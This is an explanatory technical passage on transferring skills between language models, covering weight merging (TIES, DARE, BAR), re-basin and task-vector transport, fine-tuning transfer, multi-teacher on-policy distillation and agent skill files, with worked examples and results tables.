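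The result is (0.7, 0.7, 0), which the method multiplies by λ and adds to the base weights. With λ = 1, the merged model includes skill 2's full change to the second weight and omits only its small change to the third, while the change to the first weight is 0.1 too large for skill 2. The merge is much worse for skill 1, which needed the second weight to fall by 0.5. That weight rises by 0.7, a difference of 1.2. Plain averaging would have left it 0.6 away from the value each skill needed. When two skills need opposite changes to a weight, TIES therefore uses the change for one skill, which helps only if the other skill doesn't depend on that weight. In a large model, TIES may favour one skill at some weights and the other skill at others.

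DARE, which Le Yu and colleagues introduced, randomly drops each entry of a task vector with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p, so that the expected value of every entry stays the same. With p = 0.5, one draw might turn the two task vectors into (1.6, 0, 0.2) and (0, 1.4, −0.1), whose average is (0.8, 0.7, 0.05). In this draw, skill 1 has lost its change to the second weight, and skill 2 has lost its change to the first, although skill 1's change there is in the same direction. Both entries for the second weight have a one in four chance of surviving together, and if they do, they still conflict. Dropping entries at random makes little sense for three weights, but over billions of weights the errors from dropping some entries and enlarging others can largely cancel. Developers often use DARE before TIES.

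The merging method also affects how long the specialists should train. Kozodoi and colleagues trained theirs for between a quarter and five times the number of steps that was best for a specialist used alone. They used the five skills of *MergeBench* (2025), a collection of tests for merged models, and averaged the accuracy on four of them. Plain averaging worked best with specialists that had stopped training early, and its accuracy fell by 14 to 23 percentage points when they had trained for five times the optimal number of steps. TIES usually worked best with specialists that had trained too long, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than with individually optimal ones. This is probably because long training adds both useful changes and noise, and TIES removes some of the noise.

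### Model size, base model and number of skills

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) report that larger models merge better. They ran 384 experiments merging versions of Google's PaLM-2 with 1 to 64 billion weights. The specialists covered eight kinds of task, including summarising and answering multiple-choice questions. Some started from the plain pretrained model and others from a stronger version that had already learned to follow instructions. The table shows the results for task arithmetic, where 1.00 means that the merged model matched the specialists on their own tasks. The last column shows a single model trained on all eight kinds of task together.

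| Weights | Plain base, 2 skills | Plain base, 8 skills | Strong base, 2 skills | Strong base, 8 skills | Strong base, joint training on 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 8 billion | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 24 billion | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 64 billion | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The strength of the base model mattered more than its size. With eight skills, the strong model with 1 billion weights kept more of its specialists' performance than the plain one with 64 billion. This may partly be the same effect as with CLIP, since a base model that already does the tasks fairly well starts closer to 1.00. With the strong base and eight skills, all four merging methods in the study scored 0.93 at 64 billion weights. At 24 billion, plain averaging scored only 0.77, while task arithmetic scored 0.92.

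A larger comparison, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, covers 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Its nine specialists for each size of Qwen2.5 covered five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. The average prediction error over all nine subjects followed the formula

L(N, k) = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

N is the number of weights in the model and k is the number of specialists merged. L∞ is the error that remains however many specialists are merged, and A and b are fitted constants. If b is close to zero, going from one specialist to two reduces the error by about half of A, but going from five to six reduces it by only about a thirtieth of A. In the experiments, merging five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement from merging all nine, and merging six gave about 90%.

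Larger models had lower errors at every k. With nine specialists, the average error was 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights and 0.430 at 32 billion, although larger models also predict text better without merging. The choice of method again made little difference at scale, and the four methods were within about 2% of each other by eight specialists for the 32-billion-weight model.

Adding specialists helped in this study and adding skills lowered the scores in the PaLM-2 study, but these results are compatible because the studies tested their merges differently. Wang and colleagues tested every merge on all nine subjects, so a new specialist could improve a subject that the merge had not yet covered. Yadav and colleagues tested each merge only on the skills it contained, so a new skill could only interfere with the others or help them. Merging more specialists therefore makes a model broader but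 usually weakens it at each speciality. The nine Qwen specialists also had closely related subjects and all learned from solutions written by one model, DeepSeek-R1, so skills with less in common might not combine as well.

Merging models that unrelated people have published gives much smaller gains. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models and tested merges of them on 16 general benchmarks. Only a quarter of the individual versions scored higher than their base model. Merging all twelve with task arithmetic raised the average score by about 1 point over the base, and TIES raised it by 0.1. Two other methods, both more elaborate, lowered it by 2.4 and 5.4 points and moved the weights much further from the base. Because the benchmarks measured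 general ability, the study doesn't show whether each version's special skill survived.

### Merging compared with joint training

Someone with all the training data could instead train one model on all of it (joint training). In the PaLM-2 experiments with the strong base and eight skills, this beat merging at every size. The results were closer on kinds of task that none of the specialists had trained on. With the strong 64-billion-weight base, merging eight specialists improved on the base model's score there by 9%, and joint training improved on it by 5%. At 24 billion weights, both methods gained 18%. But with the plain 64-billion-weight base, joint training gained 72% and task arithmetic 35%.

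Joint training also beat merging in two recent comparisons on narrower tasks. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a test with a small decision-making model and four specialists, the best merge that hadn't been tuned on the test questions kept 64% of what the specialists had learned. Joint training scored 56 points higher. Averaging the predictions of separate models, which avoids conflicts between weights, didn't match joint training either. This suggests that conflicting weights were only part of the problem and the jointly trained model also benefited from training on all the specialists' examples. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) reports that merged customer-support specialists didn't match joint training, and that adding a fourth specialist to a merge of three didn't raise the average score.

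*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is an exception. It compares merged and jointly trained models on AppWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks with simulated apps, and finds no statistically significant difference on the main measure. All the specialists learned by reinforcement learning within this one benchmark, and their task vectors were nearly orthogonal, so they conflicted little. The test couldn't detect differences of one or two tasks, so either method could still have a small advantage.

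Merging therefore makes most sense when joint training isn't possible, for example because the specialist models already exist and their training data is private. Even then, someone has to test the merged model on every skill.

### Training specialists to be joined

Developers can avoid some conflicts by planning the merge before they train the specialists. In Branch-Train-Merge (2022), copies of a partly trained language model each continued training on a different kind of text, and the developers then averaged their weights. Its successor, Branch-Train-MiX, keeps much of each copy separate in a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model has several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that selects which of them process each token. The developers then train the combined model, including the router.

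*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the research institute Ai2, adapts this idea for organisations that can't share their data. Each organisation receives a model trained on public text, adds a new expert to it, and trains that expert on its own data. The original expert and the shared layers stay frozen, so all the new experts learn to work with the same weights. The organisations then send back their experts' weights but not their data. An organisation can later withdraw by having its expert removed.

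The combined model scored on average 41% higher, in relative terms, than the model trained only on public text. It also beat an ordinary mixture of experts trained with the same amount of computing on half as much data. A mixture of experts trained on all the data with twice the computing did slightly better than FlexOlmo, so keeping the data separate reduced performance only slightly. However, sending weights instead of documents doesn't by itself guarantee privacy, because a model can memorise parts of its training text.

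Freezing the shared layers works less well for skills that change how a model behaves. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tried to teach a model to use software tools this way, which requires new special tokens. With the shared layers frozen, the specialist scored 20.3 on tool use, about the same as before training. When training could also change the input and output embeddings, it scored 46.4. Their own method, BAR, freezes less:

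1. Start with a finished chat model with 7 billion weights, and keep its feed-forward networks as a frozen "anchor" expert.
2. For each new skill, put one new expert next to the anchor and train this pair separately. Mathematics and code go through continued training on a large body of text, SFT and reinforcement learning, while tool use and safety need only SFT. Each later stage leaves fewer of the shared layers frozen.
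3. Combine the anchor and the four new experts in one model, averaging the shared layers where they have diverged.
4. Freeze everything except the router and train it on 5% of the SFT data.

Only the third step averages weights, and it leaves the experts intact. The table compares BAR with other ways of adding the four skills. The overall score also includes knowledge, reasoning and chat.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
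|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Four specialists, each on its own skill | – | 55.8 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 94.6 |
| Averaged specialists, without continued training on text | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 |
| Averaged specialists, with continued training on text | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
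| Joint retraining, without continued training on text | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Joint retraining, all stages | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

BAR nearly matched all four specialists, whereas averaging the weights of complete models failed. The collapse to 6.5 after continued training on text probably happened because that training moved the models too far apart, as seems to have happened in the failed merges by Harmon and colleagues. The specialists also needed a form of replay. The mathematics specialist's overall score at the SFT stage was 36.8 with general examples in its SFT data and 25.8 without them.

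Adding the new skills lowered the chat score from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7 in BAR, while joint retraining lowered it to about 43 or 44. BAR is also larger than the retrained models, which have a single expert per layer, so its advantage over the less compute-intensive form of retraining may partly come from its size. BAR needs to run most of its experts for each token. It scored 48.2 overall with four of the five active, but only 38.8 with two.

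BAR's main advantage is that a developer can replace one skill without retraining the rest. When Morrison and colleagues swapped in a better code expert, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category fell by more than half a point. Separate training also saves work when a developer adds skills one at a time. With joint retraining, the developer trains on one skill, then two, then three, so adding ten skills takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 rounds of single-skill training. BAR takes ten, plus a short router training each time. But switching to a better anchor model requires retraining all the experts.

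### Merging in released models

Some developers routinely merge weights when making a model. Yadav and colleagues name Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 as examples, and describe a common use of merging, which is to combine versions that differ in their data, settings or stage of training. This resembles a model soup, and is meant to make one model more reliable rather than to combine separately trained skills.

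Cohere built Command A, a model for businesses that it released in 2025, by training specialist models in areas such as code and mathematics and merging them into one. This let different teams work in parallel. Hitit and colleagues cite Cohere's technical report as evidence that a merged model can keep much of its specialists' performance in their own areas but doesn't surpass it.

These examples date from 2024 and 2025. Companies with closed models publish few details of their training, so outsiders can't tell how much merging contributes to the strongest models of 2026.

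## Moving a skill to a network with different weights

Merging relies on a shared base. The weights of networks that started from different random numbers don't correspond, so a task vector or adapter made for one has no predictable effect on another. Researchers have tried to translate such changes between networks. The main alternative is distillation, which doesn't need matching weights.

### The same units in a different order

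A network can compute y = x as relu(x) − relu(−x), where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. One of its two hidden units (the units between input and output) responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order.

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | x |
| Second | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | x |
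| Average of the two | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Both networks work perfectly, but their average outputs 0 for every input.

Adding a task vector also fails. Suppose further training teaches the first network to double positive inputs by raising its first output weight from 1 to 2. The task vector is then +1 in that position. In the second network, that position holds the weight for negative inputs, −1, so adding the task vector changes it to 0. The second network still returns positive inputs unchanged, but it now outputs 0 for every negative input.

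Reordering the second network's units before the addition solves the problem. Reordering the units in a layer never changes what a network computes, as long as each unit keeps its connections. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. A layer of 512 units has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, and three such layers have about 10³⁴⁹⁸. The random starting weights largely determine which of these orders a network ends up with.

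*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced methods for finding an order of units that makes two networks match. One runs the same examples through both networks and pairs the units that respond most alike. Another compares the weights directly, which requires no examples and takes a few seconds to a few minutes. The name refers to basins, regions of weight space where the error is low. Reordering one network's units moves it into the other's basin without changing its behaviour.

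After reordering, Ainsworth and colleagues could average two independently trained image-recognition networks with no loss barrier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. On the larger ImageNet collection, reordering lowered the barrier but did not remove it. They also constructed networks for which no reordering removes the barrier, so the method's success depends on how the networks were trained. Merging more than two networks is harder because the original method aligns each one with the average of the others, which may itself perform poorly. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) proposes merging them in pairs instead.

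Re-basin also requires two networks of the same shape whose units correspond one to one. If one network spreads a feature over three units and the other over two, no reordering of units can match them exactly.

### Reapplying a change to the next version

In practice, a skill is easiest to move to a new version of the same model. A company that has fine-tuned version 1 can add the resulting task vector to version 2. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* with the 8-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1. They took the change in weights that had turned the plain Llama 3.0 into the chat model, Instruct, and added it to the plain Llama 3.1.

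| Model | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Following instructions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, plain | 56.6% | 19.3% | 36.4% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 with the change from 3.0 | 79.8% | 29.9% | 83.3% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct (the source) | 81.1% | 28.8% | 76.6% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (Meta's own fine-tuning) | 86.5% | 50.3% | 80.5% | 72.9% |

The new model nearly matched or beat the source in every column. In school mathematics, it gained 23.2 of the 24.5 points that separated the plain Llama 3.1 from the source, or 95%. The transferred change also carried over a side effect, lowering Llama 3.1's general knowledge score by about 2 points, as the original fine-tuning had done to Llama 3.0. Meta's own fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 gave much better results in harder mathematics than the transfer did, probably because Meta had improved its training between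 the versions, and a change taken from the older version lacks those improvements.

A narrower skill transferred just as well. Fine-tuning Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 30.8% to 43.2%. Adding the same weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct raised its score from 27.7% to 43.2%. The method offered no gain for Sinhala, because Llama 3.1 Instruct already scored higher than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

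To find out how far apart two versions can be, Lin and colleagues used five saved states from the training of OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one on the same mathematics examples and then swapped the resulting weight changes between them. The table shows how the last state's score in school mathematics changed.

| Source of the change added to the last state | Score |
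|---|---|
| No change | 65.5% |
| State after 300,000 steps of the first training stage | 19.6% |
| State after 600,000 steps | 17.3% |
| State at the end of the first stage, 929,000 steps | 70.3% |
| State 6,000 steps into the second stage, halfway through it | 77.1% |
| Direct fine-tuning of the last state | 75.5% |

A change from a nearby state worked slightly better than retraining, while a change from a distant one ruined the model. All five states came from a single training run, so a shared origin doesn't guarantee that a transfer will work. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the two versions are linearly mode-connected. A user can easily check whether a transfer worked by testing the resulting model. If the model needs further training, starting from the transferred change makes that training faster.

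### Translating a change between architectures

*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) applied re-basin to task vectors, in order to move fine-tuning to a new release without retraining or extra data. Models of different sizes have no matching positions to reorder, however. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, therefore compare the models' activity. Their method, Theseus, runs the same examples through both models and, for each layer, finds the rotation or reflection that best lines up the source's activity with the target's. It then applies these to the task vector:

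τ_target = T_out · τ_source · T_inᵀ

T_in lines up the layer's inputs and T_out its outputs. For the two small networks above, T_in for the output layer would swap the two hidden units. Theseus only has to run the models, so it needs no gradients or training steps.

The researchers tested it on versions of CLIP and measured average accuracy on eight image-recognition tasks. The last column shows the gain from the transferred change as a share of the gain from fine-tuning the target directly.

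| Target compared with source | Unchanged target | With transferred change | Fine-tuned target | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, different training data | 60.3% | 75.5% | 92.3% | 47% |
| Wider layers | 58.8% | 69.5% | 90.4% | 34% |
| Wider layers and twice as many | 73.6% | 80.2% | 94.6% | 32% |

The amount of alignment data differs between rows, so they aren't strictly comparable. Simpler methods helped little or not at all. For the target with the same design, adding the task vector directly gained 0.3 points and a re-basin method gained 1.1. For the wider target, filling the missing positions with zeros lowered accuracy slightly.

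Some tasks transferred much better than others. In the wider model, accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 57.1% to 77.2%, but accuracy on traffic signs rose only from 49.6% to 59.5%, while fine-tuning reached 98.6% on traffic signs. Anyone with labelled examples and a little computing time would do far better by fine-tuning. Transfer can also shorten fine-tuning. A target that started with the transferred change took 50 training steps to reach the level that ordinary fine-tuning reached after 150.

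Theseus also worked on T5, an older family of language models. Rinaldi and colleagues moved changes from a version with 3 billion weights to a smaller one, then trained only a simple classifier on top of it. Most of the tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The transferred change raised accuracy from 57.9% to 79.9% with 20 batches of training examples, and from 81.9% to 85.8% with 100 batches, so it helped more when examples were scarce. Choosing between a few labels is a much simpler skill than writing a program or carrying out a long task, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on current chat models.

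The same formula could in principle translate a LoRA adapter. An adapter's change is the product BA, and T_out(BA)T_inᵀ equals (T_out B)(A T_inᵀ), which is also a product of two thin matrices of the same rank. The translated adapter would probably lose as much as the task vectors did. Trans-LoRA, a 2024 method from researchers at MIT and IBM, trains a new adapter instead. The old model answers synthetic questions with its adapter attached, and the new adapter is trained on the answers. This form of distillation doesn't require the original training data, but it still requires training.

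### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised distillation in 2015 as a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. For a language model, the usual error compares the two models' probabilities for the next token:

L = −Σ q(k) log p(k)

Here q(k) is the teacher's probability for token k, p(k) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Training adds up this error over all positions in the text.

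Suppose that after "Take one tablet" the teacher gives 60% to "twice", 30% to "daily" and 10% to "with", while the student gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. The error is −(0.6 ln 0.2 + 0.3 ln 0.5 + 0.1 ln 0.3), or 1.29. Its minimum is 0.90, reached when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, and the difference of about 0.40 is the KL divergence. Training on these probabilities gives the student information about all three words and their relative likelihood, while a single written answer would include only one of them.

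The formula doesn't include weights, so the two models can differ in size and design. But they normally need the same token vocabulary, because otherwise their probabilities refer to different tokens. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this requirement is unusual among training methods.

A student trained only on teacher-written answers learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. Once it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation its training didn't cover, and another mistake becomes more likely. An analysis from imitation learning research suggests that the total error can grow with the square of the answer's length, and that training on the student's own attempts can reduce this to growth in proportion to length. Lambert treats the analysis as an analogy for language models, since its assumptions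 don't hold exactly.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades each token. The grade is log(q/p), where q and p are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the token the student chose, so it is zero when both models assign it the same probability. In the example, the student would receive ln(0.6/0.2) = +1.10 for "twice" and ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10 for "with", so training would make "twice" more likely and "with" less likely. As *Open-MOPD* (2026) describes, the teacher can process the finished answer in a single pass, without writing anything itself.

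The grades can be extreme. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it one in a million, the grade is about −13. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its models, describes a second stage of distillation that prevents grades from falling below about −0.22 to keep training stable.

### Access and cost

The two kinds of distillation need different access to the teacher.

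| | Teacher writes the answers | Teacher grades the student's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the teacher | Its text is enough | Its probabilities for any text the student writes |
| Vocabulary of tokens | Can differ | Normally the same |
| Work for the teacher | Writes each answer once, for any number of students | Reads every new answer |
| Work for the student | Trains | Writes new answers and trains |
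| Tasks for agents | Recorded attempts are enough | Needs a live environment |

The last row matters for skills such as operating a website, where each action changes what the agent sees next. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) points out that using recorded attempts avoids running the environment during training, but the recordings cover only the situations the teacher reached.

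Someone without access to a teacher's weights usually has only the text it produces, and many companies also hide the reasoning their models write before answering. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) works around this by prompting the teacher for a brief solution and then prompting it to expand on that solution. The student learns from the fuller explanation, which may not be the reasoning that led the teacher to its answer.

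Distillation takes far longer than copying a file. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. Suppose a teacher with 32 billion weights grades text from a student with 8 billion. For each token, generating it with the student takes 16 billion operations, training the student on it takes 48 billion, and grading it with the teacher takes 64 billion. A run of 100 million tokens then takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or nine hours on a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The real time would be longer, because generating text one token at a time uses processors inefficiently. Copying the teacher's 64 GB file over a fast network takes less than a minute, although running the copy requires a larger computer than running the student.

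### Several teachers and one student

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) combines the skills of several specialists in one model. Like merging, it lets separate teams train separate specialists, but the combination happens through training instead of arithmetic on the weights. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, used it for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights of which 15 billion are active for each token. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages:

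1. Supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of examples turns the base model into a general assistant.
2. Separate copies become specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, mostly through reinforcement learning.
3. The student answers questions from all these areas, and the specialist for each area grades the student's answers token by token.

Xiaomi used a frozen copy of the student from before the third stage as the teacher for tests on which no specialist did better. This resembles replay with a KL penalty.

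| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Customer service with tools (Tau2-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Finding obscure facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
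| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

The student slightly surpassed its teachers in mathematics, programming and customer service. This may be because Xiaomi's default method combines the teachers' grades with an ordinary reward for good answers, though differences of less than a point could be chance. In software repair, the student achieved 88% of the available improvement.

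Web search transferred poorly, with the student gaining only 2.9 of a possible 9.2 points. Its teacher was the only one in the comparison trained with supervised fine-tuning, which tends to move a model further from its starting behaviour than reinforcement learning does. This may have made the teacher harder for the student to imitate. Long searches also give small differences more chances to accumulate. In creative writing, the student lost some of its earlier skill, even with a frozen copy of itself as the teacher.

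*MOPD* (2026), a later paper from Xiaomi, compared MOPD with other methods. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, MOPD closed 91% to 95% of the gap between the original student and the specialist in every area. It did better overall than weight merging, fine-tuning on teacher-written answers, and reinforcement learning on all the areas, either together or in turn.

Other developers of open-weight models quickly adopted the approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics, programming and agent tasks, then distilling them into one model. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek compares the student's and teachers' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, instead of only for the token the student sampled. Lambert counts more than ten teachers each for DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's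 Nemotron 3 Ultra, and nine for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 also uses MOPD, after three stages of reinforcement learning. But the method is far from universal. NVIDIA, for example, used it for Nemotron 3.5 Super but not for the related Lightning model.

### Related teachers and uneven learning

These teachers and students have different weights, but they are usually closely related. NVIDIA created the teachers for Nemotron 3.5 Super from the same saved state that became the student. *MOPD* calls this shared origin critical for stable training. A teacher that writes very differently from the student gives low grades to much of the student's writing, even for harmless differences in style, and those grades can outweigh the useful ones. When the teachers don't share the student's origin, developers can prepare the student by first fine-tuning it briefly on examples, according to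 *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026).

Another remedy applies the idea of a task vector to a model's outputs. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Δ-MOPD, a method that measures how specialist training changed the teacher's score for each token and trains the student to make the same change to its starting score. If training raised the teacher's score for a token from 1 to 3 and the student's starting score was 0.5, the student's target is 2.5. The student can then learn the skill without copying the teacher's earlier behavior. The method requires the teacher's original weights as well as its final ones.

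One student with many teachers may also learn some skills faster than others. In the version that *Nash-MOPD* (2026) describes, the error is an average over tokens, so long answers count for more. If answers average 10,000 tokens for mathematics questions and 500 for ordinary instructions, a training set with equal numbers of each has 95% of its answer tokens in mathematics. Developers therefore have to adjust the mixture of questions or how much each skill counts toward the error.

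*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* cites work in which carefully tuned training on teacher-written answers did as well as MOPD, and weight merging achieved most of the gain. In the paper's own experiments with specialists for images and text, merging alone closed 67% of the gap between the base model and the teachers. Since the specialists share a base, a developer can merge them first, which takes little compute, and then use distillation to recover what merging lost.

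### Performance beyond the training tasks

A student can score well on the subjects used for distillation without learning everything its teacher can do. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, first tested this with a small model with 100 million weights that had learned to solve arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, then used it to teach another copy on problems of the same length. On these problems, the student gained 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement. On problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither copy had practised, it gained only 76% to 86%.

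The next experiment used Qwen3-8B and three teachers made from it, each trained on a different collection of mathematics problems. The students reached 97.1% of their teachers' scores on two easier tests, but on harder competition problems they scored an average of 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B. They could have copied this decline from their teachers, which had dropped 11.4 points. But a student taught by the much stronger Qwen3-32B also lost 3.0 points on the hard problems.

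The size of these losses partly reflects how Wang and colleagues grouped the tests. They counted a test as outside the training range if at least one of the three specialist teachers scored at most 97% as high as the original model, which selects the tests where narrow training does harm. This problem doesn't affect the arithmetic experiment or their tests of combined skills.

In one of those tests, a student learned programming from one teacher and the use of long documents from another. It improved at both, but its score on questions about long programs, which require both skills, stayed at 44%, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. Another student learned programming and tool use, and its score for repairing software as an agent rose from 6.6% to 8.1%, less than half the way to its teacher's 9.8%. A student that learned mathematics and the use of long documents improved on one test that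 required both skills and got slightly worse on another.

Broader training data reduced the problem. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the researchers replaced 10% of the school-level problems with a more varied collection of mathematics. The student then beat the original model on all five mathematics tests. On the two hardest, it matched the teacher's success rate with eight attempts per problem. The teacher already had the wider ability, and the student learned much more of it when the training questions required it.

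Replay also helped. Wang and colleagues added programming questions to one student's mathematics training and had the original Qwen3-8B grade those answers. This improved five of eight scores outside the training range and raised the result on one mathematics competition from 60.8% to 67.5%, while the school mathematics score fell by only 0.2 points. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain is equivalent to two more correct answers, and the researchers did not repeat the training to check how much the results vary.

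## Passing skills on as text instead of weights

Adapters, merging and distillation all store a skill in weights. A developer can also write the skill down and put the text into a model's context, which works even if the model's weights are secret.

### How text gives a model a skill

Suppose a company's part numbers combine a year, a letter for the factory and a serial number, so that 26L0417 is part 417 from Leeds in 2026. A model that has never seen this system can usually decode a new part number if the prompt contains a few decoded examples. This is called in-context learning. The weights don't change, so the model doesn't forget anything, and removing the examples restores its earlier behaviour.

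An agent depends on its harness to reuse a lesson in a later session. The harness is the program around the model, and it stores the agent's notes, gives it tools and carries out its actions.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent writes notes after each attempt and reads them before the next. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an early agent that improved this way in ScienceWorld, a simulation with tasks such as growing a plant. On repeated attempts at the same task, it scored 23 points higher than Reflexion, an earlier agent that also learned from written reflections. CLIN's stored lessons raised its score on the first attempt at a new task by 13 points, and updating them during those tasks added another 7.

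Once the notes no longer fit in the context, the harness has to retrieve the relevant ones. A common method is to represent each note and the current request as lists of numbers, then select the notes whose lists are closest to the request's.

Notes record what one agent has experienced, while a skill file describes how to do a kind of task and can be given to agents that have never tried it.

### Loading a skill file

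Anthropic introduced a format for skill files, Agent Skills, in October 2025. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, explain, each skill is a folder that must contain a file named SKILL.md with instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. The harness loads it in stages. For a skill in reconciling invoices, the steps are:

1. At the start of a session, the harness puts the name and a short description of every installed skill into the context.
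2. The user asks the agent to reconcile March's invoices. The model recognises that one description fits and requests that skill's SKILL.md.
3. The harness adds the full instructions to the context, such as to match invoices by order number and report any difference above £5.
4. If the instructions refer to a script that reads the bank's files, the agent runs it. The script's output enters the context, but its code doesn't have to.
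5. The session ends and the context disappears, but the folder remains for the next session.

Loading in stages saves space. The median SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens, so 100 files of that length would take up about 120,000 tokens if the harness loaded them all at once. Their descriptions, at 50 tokens each, would take up only 5,000.

Unlike an adapter, a skill file can be used by models from different makers. Li and colleagues used the same skill folders with models from eight companies, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source harness OpenHands. They counted 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and about two million a few months later, although the same skill may appear in more than one of their sources. Some public skill files may be malicious.

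### Files by people and files by models

*SkillsBench* measures how much skill files help. Its 87 tasks include detecting network intrusions and analysing laboratory data, and a program checks each result. People wrote the skill files, which had to describe a general procedure without revealing the answer. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average success rate rose from 33.9% without the files to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

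In three of the combinations, the model also wrote its own skill files before starting the task.

| Model and harness | Success without skill files | Change with human-written files | Change with self-written files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

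Some of the self-written files contained mistakes stated confidently, and in other cases the model never opened the files while solving the task. Writing them also took effort away from the task. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports a smaller loss, 1.3 points on average, for an earlier version of the benchmark.

The models wrote these files before practising the task, so the files could contain only what the models already knew. A human-written file can supply knowledge that the model lacks. This would explain why the human-written files helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and much less in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), which make up a lot of what models see in training. On one intrusion-detection task, the success rate rose from zero to 81.5%. The results for self-written files don't show whether a model could write a good file after practising.

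Short files worked better than long ones. Compact and standard-length files raised the success rate by about 20 points, while the most comprehensive files raised it by only 0.7. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the tasks with long files may also be harder. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the files lowered the success rate, often because they prescribed an elaborate procedure when the model's usual approach was better.

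The 16.6-point average gain is probably higher than a typical user would see, because Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skill files made no measurable difference. They also supplied the right files for each task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 of the same tasks and found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load, or had to search for them among 34,000 files.

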